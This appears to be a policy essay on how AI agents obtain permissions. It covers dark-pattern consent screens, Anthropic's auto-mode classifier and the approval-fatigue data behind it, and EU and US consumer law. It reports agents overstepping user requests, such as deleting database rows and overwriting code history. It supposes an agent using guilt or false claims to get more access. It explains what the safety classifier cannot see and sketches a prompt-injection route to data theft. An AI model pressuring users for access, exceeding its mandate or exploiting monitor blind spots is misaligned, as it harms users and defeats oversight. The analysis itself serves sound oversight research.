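An agent can also ask for access in conversation, without a permission screen, so a regulator who collects screenshots of those screens will miss the request. For example, the agent might say, "I would have caught that deadline if I could read your inbox." It can ask just after it has been helpful, when the user feels the lack of that access, and tailor the request to the information it has about the user.

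No source discussed here documents an agent doing this to obtain a permission, but chatbots do ask for more information than users first offer. When Joshi and colleagues tested a question about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude both asked for the dimensions of the room. After questions about laboratory results, ChatGPT invited the user to share the report. Either request could simply lead to a better answer, as similar questions from a good salesman or doctor would.

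People seem bad at noticing when a chatbot steers them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants without any protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A short, well-timed warning cut this to 53.7% but didn't lead people to flag more manipulative turns, and 80% of people across all groups never flagged one. No group received honest advice, so we can't tell how much the manipulation contributed to the 71.7%, and none of the recommendations concerned permissions.

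Vendors might not intend such persuasion. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026), a review of 28 studies, reports that models can become manipulative because their training rewards manipulation or because they imitate manipulative text. In one of the studies, users described conversational agents as pushy, mothering and passive-aggressive. If training rewards an agent for completing tasks that require access, the agent could learn to ask for that access persuasively.

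A researcher could test for this by giving an agent tasks that need one more permission than it has, denying that permission, and collecting the replies over many runs. In a neutral reply, the agent states what is missing and what it can still do. Guilt, urgency or a false claim that the task is impossible would be evidence of the pattern, as would bringing up the permission again in later, unrelated tasks.

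### Designs that push towards caution

Some of the same products discourage broad grants. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced warning labels and an optional stricter setting for people at higher risk of attack. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully solved, above all prompt injection. ChatGPT's "Allow all actions" comes with a risk warning and is not in the standard account-wide menu. "Always allow" does not appear for actions that need an extra safety review.

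Codex's wording goes further, with OpenAI's developer documentation calling the setting that removes its file and network limits "danger-full-access". By default, the user, not a model, reviews approval requests, and OpenAI keeps network access off in the standard local mode. In ChatGPT's desktop app, TechFinitive found the narrowest of three access levels switched on, while the broadest carried a warning about data loss and leaks. The warning about data loss was accurate, since a bug that made Codex delete users' home folders affected only computers with full access.

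A true warning passes the fairness test because it tells people something they need to know. It can still mislead, for instance if "danger" puts someone off a setting that is harmless on an isolated test machine. A label may also fail to change behaviour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the AI's influence on what people chose.

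These examples suggest that not every vendor will adopt all eight patterns. OpenAI puts warnings on its broadest modes but also offers an "Always allow" option that is easier to give than to take back, so an inspector has to judge each screen separately.

### Do the banner results transfer?

The obvious reason for doubt is that people who install an agent want it to do work for them. Visitors to a website see no benefit in accepting a cookie, so making refusal slightly harder may be enough to change their answer. The Notion user, by contrast, was asking for a standing grant before anyone had encouraged one. Layout should matter less when preferences are that firm.

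Higher stakes should also make people more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information. But these software professionals were describing their own habits, and cookie surveys greatly overestimated how often people customise their settings. High stakes also don't guarantee resistance, since aggressive screens nearly quadrupled acceptance of a paid service in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

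Continued use of an agent could weaken or strengthen a nudge's effect. Wu and colleagues found that people become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake, so a user talked into granting too much access may later correct it. But a third of the practitioners in Salerno's survey had become less careful over time. A permission mode also stays in force until somebody changes it, so a nudge that works once at set-up can affect thousands of later actions.

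The closest study to a direct test is *Options, Not Clicks*. Each of its 16 participants handled some tasks with the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", where "Always Allow" gave unlimited use of a tool. For other tasks they used a design called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary. They chose the unlimited version in 13.3% of decisions and the bounded version in 46.3%, and 15 of the 16 showed the same pattern. Permission choices clearly respond to what is on the screen. But ConLeash changed what the option meant, not how prominent it was, so the 33-point difference does not estimate the effect of a hidden link. It suggests that many people want fewer prompts but still want some limits, and that their choices on a screen that offers only a broad standing permission will misrepresent what they want.

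The banner effect probably works in the same direction in agent permission screens, but its size there is a guess. It seems most likely to hold in full for prompts in the middle of a task, which, like banners, interrupt what people are trying to do. A smaller effect is more plausible at set-up, when people are thinking about the agent.

### A forecast for 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people set up an agent and 50% would choose the broad mode on a fair screen. If the vendor moved the narrow mode behind a "customise" link and the 22-point banner effect carried over in full, 72,000 people would choose the broad mode. The design would account for 22,000 of them, or about three in ten.

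If the effect were half as large, 61,000 people would choose the broad mode, and the extra 11,000 would make up nearly one in five of its users. If there were no effect, the number would stay at 50,000, and the link would only waste the time of people who want the narrow mode.

The estimate depends on the assumption that 50% of users would pick the broad mode on a fair screen. If 90% would, no design could add more than 10,000 people. The banner figure is also uncertain. Its confidence interval of 15 to 29 points implies 15,000 to 29,000 extra users, even if the effect transfers fully to agent permission screens. Some of these users will find that the broad mode suits them, and others will never notice a difference, so not all of them are victims.

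A randomised experiment with new users of a real agent could show which of the three forecasts is right. One group would see both modes with equal buttons, a second would have to click a link to reach the narrow mode, and a third would have to click a link to reach the broad mode. The third screen, a reversal borrowed from Graßl and colleagues, would help if most people wanted the broad mode anyway. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two screens would be about 4 points, small enough to distinguish a 22-point difference from an 11-point one, and an 11-point difference from none.

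Two weeks later, the researchers would show everyone a plain list of what their agent can do and ask them to choose again on the fair screen. If people from the steered group switch to the narrow mode more often than people who chose the broad mode freely, the original design overrode their preferences. If both groups keep the broad mode at the same rate, users probably came to want many of the extra grants.

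The researchers should also record what the agents do with the access. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a model. It measured how many excessive actions each permission system blocked, whether the agent still completed the required ones, and how much of the user's time the system took. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, so no real mailbox was at risk. Salerno and colleagues report that rules users wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than approval one action at a time, and that people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went through. An experiment that counted only how many people chose the narrow mode would miss these failures.

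## When a broad default is justified: the problem of approval fatigue

People's readiness to approve excessive actions makes it hard to protect them with more permission prompts. If a user approves almost everything, each prompt takes time, protects little and leaves the vendor with a record of consent. A vendor can then argue that a broad default is safer than asking, and sometimes the vendor will be right. Anthropic made this argument in August 2026, with an unusual amount of data, when it decided that its coding agent Claude Code should no longer ask first by default.

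### How auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. The alternative, auto mode, began in March as an optional preview. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), called the old default "purposefully conservative" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

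In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes over approving actions. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed sequence. Claude Code first applies the rules the user has written, so a command on the user's "deny" list never runs. It ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because almost any command could bypass the classifier that way. Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else and blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect unfamiliar systems or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

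The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about only the actions the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could wrongly sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

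In tests from March, the two stages together blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. They also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

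Users can correct the classifier in conversation. If they write "don't push", it blocks the agent from publishing code until they lift the ban, although the ban can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. To lift a block, the user has to be more specific, naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

### Whom Anthropic switched

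Anthropic announced the change on 7 August, and Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that it took effect on 14 August. The effect on a user depended on their plan and on whether anyone had already chosen a mode.

| Group | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users who had never set a default mode | Started their new sessions in auto mode and showed them a notice |
| Users on those plans who had set a different default | Left it in place, but could ask them once whether to switch |
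| Teams whose administrator had fixed a default | Changed nothing |
| Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider | Left auto mode optional at first, then made it the default in newer versions from late September |
| Organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law | Kept Manual as the default |

On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. This extended the design beyond programmers. In the browser, for example, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". "Automatically approve" is the default in the newer version of the side panel.

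A Claude Code user in the terminal can go back to Manual for one session by pressing Shift+Tab. To make the change last, the user edits a settings file and enters "default", which is still the technical name for Manual mode even though Manual is no longer the default. The browser version is simpler because users pick a mode from a drop-down menu and the side panel saves their choice.

### The case for fewer prompts

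Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a larger task, so they seem to read some requests.

Many users had also found ways to stop the prompts. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Auto mode is stricter than either arrangement, so switching to it can narrow what an agent may do unchecked. Anthropic's engineers had designed auto mode with people who used the no-prompts mode by default in mind, but those people kept their old default unless they accepted the one-time offer.

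To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

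The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human prompt as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more commands in this experiment, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People blocked 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which was below their usual rate.

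Testers showed approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

From May to June, Anthropic also collected real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

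### How far the data support the new default

Anthropic designed the main experiment, chose the commands and published the results on the day it announced the product change that the results support. It also gains from the change, because longer runs use more of what it sells. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be a sampling accident. But outsiders would need the commands, the prompts and the testers' instructions to judge what the gap means.

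The 97% figure doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands. The comparison with plans is also inexact, because a user who rejects a plan picks "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change. Many of the 39% probably wanted a better plan and had no worries about safety.

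The experiment is much stronger evidence, because every planted command was dangerous. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the commands early on, before the prompts had worn them down. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or found the commands hard to read. They may also not have cared, because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Fewer prompts would help with habit, and clearer prompts would help with confusion. If the testers were indifferent, the study understates how careful people are in their ordinary work. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% may not reflect fatigue either, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

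A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. The 0.4% rate from March is reassuring, but it was measured on an earlier version and on the work of Anthropic's own staff.

The larger gap in the argument is that Anthropic didn't test its classifier against a better prompt, such as one that appears rarely and states the consequence in plain words. It compared the classifier with habituated people answering the usual stream of prompts. A product could instead show users the actions flagged by the classifier's fast first filter. In Anthropic's March figures, that filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude overstepped, compared with 17% after the second stage had cleared some of the flags. This would interrupt users over about 85 in every 1,000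 harmless actions, and they might approve the dangerous ones anyway. Nobody has published a comparison of this approach with the classifier.

Anthropic's engineers acknowledged in March that auto mode, though a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions altogether, is "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. The August data show that careful checkers are rare, but a default applies to them as well, and they have the most to lose from it.

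The comparison of real sessions has a different weakness. Its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 26 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented figures). Both modes would then produce about 0.6 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000, and auto mode would have no advantage. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and early users of auto mode may have differed in skill or in the work they did. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm, so the comparison could equally understate the benefit.

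Anthropic brought in outsiders for some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so this test can't show how much the classifier adds.

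### Willison's response

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He also noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, where he wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the tool that fetches the files is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this. He would rather keep agents from reaching data or tools that could do harm.

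This objection is stronger than the one based on the 11% figure. But it is not a reason to return to Manual mode, because a person reading the prompt would probably approve the same command. It does suggest that some protection has to come from limits that depend on neither a tired human nor a classifier.

### Why ordinary errands are harder than code

Automated checks suit coding unusually well. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse many of an agent's edits, and almost everyone agrees that deleting a live database is bad. Mistakes are harder to identify and reverse when an agent handles mail or sells a keyboard. Whether it should give a buyer the seller's address depends on what the seller wants, and nobody can take back a message once the recipient has read it.

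The companies that Vorwerck presents as satisfied customers make a similar distinction. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's work, and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

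Anthropic gives browser users much the same advice. For work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files, it tells them to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider going back to manual approval. These tasks are a large part of what people want a personal agent for. The risk is reduced because Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete messages in any mode, and must still ask before entering sensitive information. But Claude can do more through its other connections. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that since July it has been able to send email and manage calendars through Microsoft 365, once an administrator allows it.

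Anthropic says its testing informed auto mode across all its products, but that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code. The published evidence for the October extension therefore comes from a different kind of work. The classifier may do just as well with mail and calendars, but its list of blocked actions is mostly about software. A planted-command study using office tasks would be fairly easy to run.

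### Could software learn what each user would allow?

If the right answer depends on the user, an assistant could learn that user's preferences and ask less often. Wu and colleagues explored this by having 205 participants each train an imaginary personal assistant on a website and answer 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel service or a bank. Participants could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for something it didn't need, and participants were warned that this could happen.

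The researchers then built a predictor from the answers of 181 participants, leaving out those who had answered "always" or "never" in fewer than five tasks. The predictor combined a language model, which received the person's earlier decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy, with a second system that looked for people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

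Accuracy depended on having a record of the person's earlier decisions. Without one it fell to 66.9%, and decisions from just one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%. About 69% of the decisions in the data were grants, so a program that granted every request would have scored slightly higher than the predictor did for a new user. That program would also have granted everything people wanted to refuse, so accuracy alone is a poor measure here. When the researchers accepted only confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would still have to answer the rest.

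The predictor has two deeper problems. First, it learned only from "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave less than half the time on average. Otherwise they asked the assistant to check with them again. The predictor therefore learned what people decide when they are willing to settle a matter, but it can't tell when they would rather be asked. Second, it copies their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that reproduced those choices would keep oversharing, and the user would see no prompt that might reveal the mistake. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem because it judges an action against the user's request and a list of dangers, rather than imitating people who approve 97% of requests.

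Learned permissions could still work for low-stakes data. Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of entertainment decisions and 22.2% of financial ones, so a vendor could let the assistant decide whether to share film preferences but have it keep asking the user about bank details.

### Telling a justified default from a manipulative one

A regulator assessing a broad default could begin by asking for evidence that it makes users better off. That evidence must measure harm to users on the tasks the default covers, since a drop in the number of prompts mainly shows that the product is smoother to use. Auto mode meets this standard well for coding, where the realistic alternative was a person who missed six out of seven dangerous commands. There is little published evidence for mail, calendars and browsing.

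Notice matters because a default has the most influence on people who don't know it exists. Anthropic announced the coding change a week ahead. Claude Code shows a notice at the top of the first terminal session that starts in auto mode, and a card in the VS Code editor that stays until the user dismisses it. Anthropic announced the October extension less prominently, in an update at the top of the August article. That month's release notes for the Claude apps list a new model and some API credits but not the new default. Users may have seen a message inside the apps, which an inspector could check with an old account.

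Turning approval prompts back on should be as easy as turning them off. One keystroke per session is excellent, and the browser's drop-down menu is good. A settings file is a poor way to make a lasting choice, even for programmers. Claude Code also pushes users toward auto mode. In Manual mode, prompts for most shell commands include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and since September, according to Anthropic's changelog, a usage report has estimated how many prompts auto mode could have spared the user. The button changes only the current session, so it is milder than a standing "always allow". But it appears when the user is most tired of being asked, and an inspector should look for nudges timed this way.

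Anthropic took some care with earlier choices. It left explicit defaults alone, and a user who declines the one-time question keeps the old setting. But users who had considered the old default and liked it had no reason to record a choice, so Anthropic counted them among those who had never made one. Showing every existing user one extra prompt, with both modes given equal prominence, would have solved this.

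A vendor that uses a study to justify a broad default should also accept the same kind of evidence for a narrower one. If it increases autonomy when a study supports doing so, but calls for more research when a study supports restraint, it is not basing its decisions on the evidence. Anthropic has made some moves towards restraint. In September it added a question before Claude first reads files outside the project folder in auto mode, with either answer saved for later. A planted-error study of outgoing messages would be a harder test. If people who saw a short, clear prompt before each message to a new recipient caught more mistakes than the classifier did, then by the reasoning it used in August, Anthropic would have to make that prompt the default, even though its agents would stop more often.

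## Bringing a case: which laws apply and what enforcement has achieved

Suppose a vendor whose agent handles mail and shopping has no evidence of this kind for its broad default. At set-up, the permission mode that lets the agent read mail, send mail and buy things without asking is already selected, above a large "Continue" button. The narrower modes are behind a grey link, and anyone who picks one is asked every few days to switch to the broad mode.

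A European regulator would probably turn first to data protection law, then to consumer protection law, and only then to the rules specific to platforms and AI. American regulators have fewer statutes to work with but have won larger sums.

### Did the user consent?

An agent that reads a person's mail processes personal data, so the vendor needs a legal ground under the GDPR. If the vendor relies on consent, it must be able to prove that the consent met the same conditions as consent to cookies.

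The preselected mode probably fails as a form of consent. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, a German lottery company had ticked a cookie box in advance, and the EU's Court of Justice held that visitors who left the tick in place had not consented. Some might never have noticed the box. Those visitors had also pressed a button to enter the draw, which weakens any argument by the vendor that its user consented by pressing "Continue".

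Bundling weakens the vendor's position because, under the GDPR's preamble, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to separate operations where that would be appropriate. The repeated requests are harder to challenge. The EU's data protection authorities list "continuous prompting" as a deceptive design in their guidance on social media, but that guidance doesn't bind courts.

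A careful vendor might argue that it doesn't need consent because it needs the mail to perform its contract with the user. In a 2023 ruling on a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice limited that ground to processing that is objectively indispensable for the service. An agent that summarises an inbox has to read the mail but doesn't need permission to send any.

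Article 25 of the GDPR may be the easiest law for a regulator to use. It requires that a product, by default, process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. The regulator's evidence would be the default setting and a description of what the user wanted done, and it would not have to show what users were thinking when they clicked.

The GDPR is less useful for the shopping half of the screen, because contract and consumer law mainly govern permission to spend money. Cross-border cases are also slow. The authority in the country where the vendor has its European base normally takes the lead, and for many American companies that country is Ireland.

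### Did the vendor distort a customer's decision?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers or keep them as customers. It bans a list of specific practices outright, along with misleading and aggressive practices in general. A general clause also bans any practice that breaches professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent, and because the distortion only has to be likely, it doesn't have to find a consumer who lost money.

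The best evidence that the hidden link distorts users' choices would be a randomised comparison with a fair screen. If the vendor's screen raised the share of users choosing the broad mode by 22 percentage points, as the missing "reject all" button did for cookies, the distortion would be hard to deny. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice helped regulators by accepting that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. But it also held that a regulator must show that the particular practice exploits those biases enough to distort behaviour.

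The list of banned practices includes "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by remote media such as phone or email. A request every few days inside an app looks similar, but a vendor would argue that the rule covers sales attempts and that its agent's settings are free.

The weak spot in this part of the case is that the directive protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and a court would have to accept that choosing a permission mode is one. The standard of professional diligence is also vague. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes rewriting it as "digital professional diligence", so that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability would clearly breach it. The brief also proposes that the directive cover every design and interaction that a consumer meets online.

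Article 25 of the Digital Services Act looks like the obvious law to use, because it forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidance on giving some choices more prominence and on asking again after a person has chosen. The Commission applied the article to the design of X's blue checkmark as part of the case in which it fined the social network €120 million in December 2025.

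However, it would probably not cover the invented screen. The article applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public, and an agent that works in a private inbox doesn't do that. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. A social network that offered an agent inside its own platform would meet the first condition but could still invoke this exclusion.

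### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

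The ban fits the invented screen poorly for two reasons. The screen's designers chose the layout, so it is doubtful that an AI system "deployed" the technique. And most people who accept too broad a mode will suffer no significant harm, even if a few lose a lot of money. The ban fits better where the agent argues for more access, for example by falsely telling a user that it will miss a medical appointment unless it can read every message. Even then, the regulator would need to link that conversation to significant harm.

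### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission wants to close some of these gaps. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and carry its substance over into a regulation, which would apply in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could still change any of the provisions below.

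Article 10 would prohibit traders from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it would apply to every trader with an online interface. An agent vendor could therefore no longer avoid the prohibition by showing that it isn't a platform.

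An annex would ban particular designs in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 banned practices. Ten are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) says the law would also target fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The ban on presenting a refusal as the wrong choice would fit a button labelled "No, I'll do everything myself". The ban on making the highlighted option look like the only one might cover the grey link, if the link is faint enough.

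The Commission could add to or modify the ten designs by delegated act, without a new law each time. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. This ban could apply to vendors that obey one rule by moving the pressure to another screen.

For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) ties these fines to a separate enforcement reform, so they depend on two proposals becoming law. National authorities would keep a lower maximum fine, which must be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned.

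#### The rules for AI agents

The proposal also has rules for "automated systems". According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, Article 3 defines these as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including entering into contracts, without needing human intervention. Dolejš adds that the definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so a simple shopping tool that follows fixed rules might count. The rules still cover a system when its user approves every purchase.

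Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers such a system to consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to make an express choice between three levels of autonomy:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes
- confirm only certain contracts, by criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price or a time limit on the choice
- confirm nothing, so that the agent concludes contracts alone

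The trader would have to provide tools for these settings that are easy to find and understand, and send the consumer a record of their choice in a form they can keep. The consumer could change that choice at any time. When the agent asks for confirmation, it would first have to give the basic information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Consumers would keep their ordinary rights even if they had given the agent full autonomy.

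A stricter rule, Article 26(4)(b), applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, whatever level of autonomy the user has chosen. A provider funded by subscriptions could therefore let its agent buy without asking, while one that earns commissions would have to have the user confirm each purchase that earns it a commission. Article 27 relaxes some duties to give information when both sides of a deal are automated. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

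The shopping half of the invented screen would not satisfy Article 26, because a mode the vendor selected in advance is not an express choice by the consumer. Matt Robb's agent sold a keyboard and gave out his home address. Article 26 would also have helped him, at least with the sale, because Muse's vendor would have had to ask at the start whether he wanted to confirm each deal.

Disclosing the address is different because it doesn't conclude a contract. Neither does reading an inbox, and most of the mail an agent sends has no legal effect. For those permissions, a regulator would again have to rely on Article 10 and the GDPR. The conflict rule has a similar gap. It covers the vendor's interest in a particular purchase, but a vendor that wants broad access in order to collect more data or keep more subscribers has no conflict with any seller.

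#### What legal scholars think of it

In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scholars' first reactions, Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years. He thinks it tackles the right subjects and fits well with existing law, including on shopping agents, which neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act covers. Dolejš reports that Busch considers the agent rules the most innovative part, and that the disclosure duty should stop agents from becoming "double agents". Busch is not a neutral judge, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work and he had urged lawmakers to stop assuming that a human always makes the decision, as *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* describes.

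In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power to update the list of dark patterns but want that power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. They also welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This clarification would help a regulator argue that choosing how an agent works is also a transactional decision. They leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough where AI agents are concerned.

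The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over whether the Commission may create outright bans by delegated act, since EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council. It also says that businesses would get little time (12 months) to redesign their interfaces. Consumers may wait much longer, because under one published timetable the act would be fully binding only by 2030.

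Other critics worry about how much work the law leaves to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, raises this concern for the campaign network European Digital Rights, but also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. The same could happen to the confirmations in Article 26. A user whose agent earns commissions might see so many prompts about conflicts of interest that they approve them all, as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

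*Agentic AI and consumer protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that existing rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Companies have argued that the EU needs no new law. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. They are partly right about the invented screen, which probably breaches both the GDPR and the 2005 directive. But proving that would take a regulator years and require an uncertain argument about transactional decisions, whereas under Article 26 it could decide the shopping part by opening a new account.

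### The American tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, would rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it affects their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

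A deception claim fits misleading labels better than hidden links. If a setting called "Needs approval" lets an agent act without approval, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude's email drafts, the FTC can compare the label with what the agent did. It would still have to show that the difference mattered to users, which is doubtful for an unsent draft. The invented screen may contain no false statement, so the FTC would have to argue that the screen's overall impression misled people, for instance by suggesting that the broad mode was the only one.

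An unfairness claim fits the screen better but requires more proof. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so unwanted purchases would count. The vendor would answer that users could have avoided them by clicking the grey link, and that the broad mode spares everyone frequent prompts they don't read. A study like Anthropic's would support the second argument if it covered shopping. Without such a study, the vendor would be asking a court to accept the benefit with no evidence.

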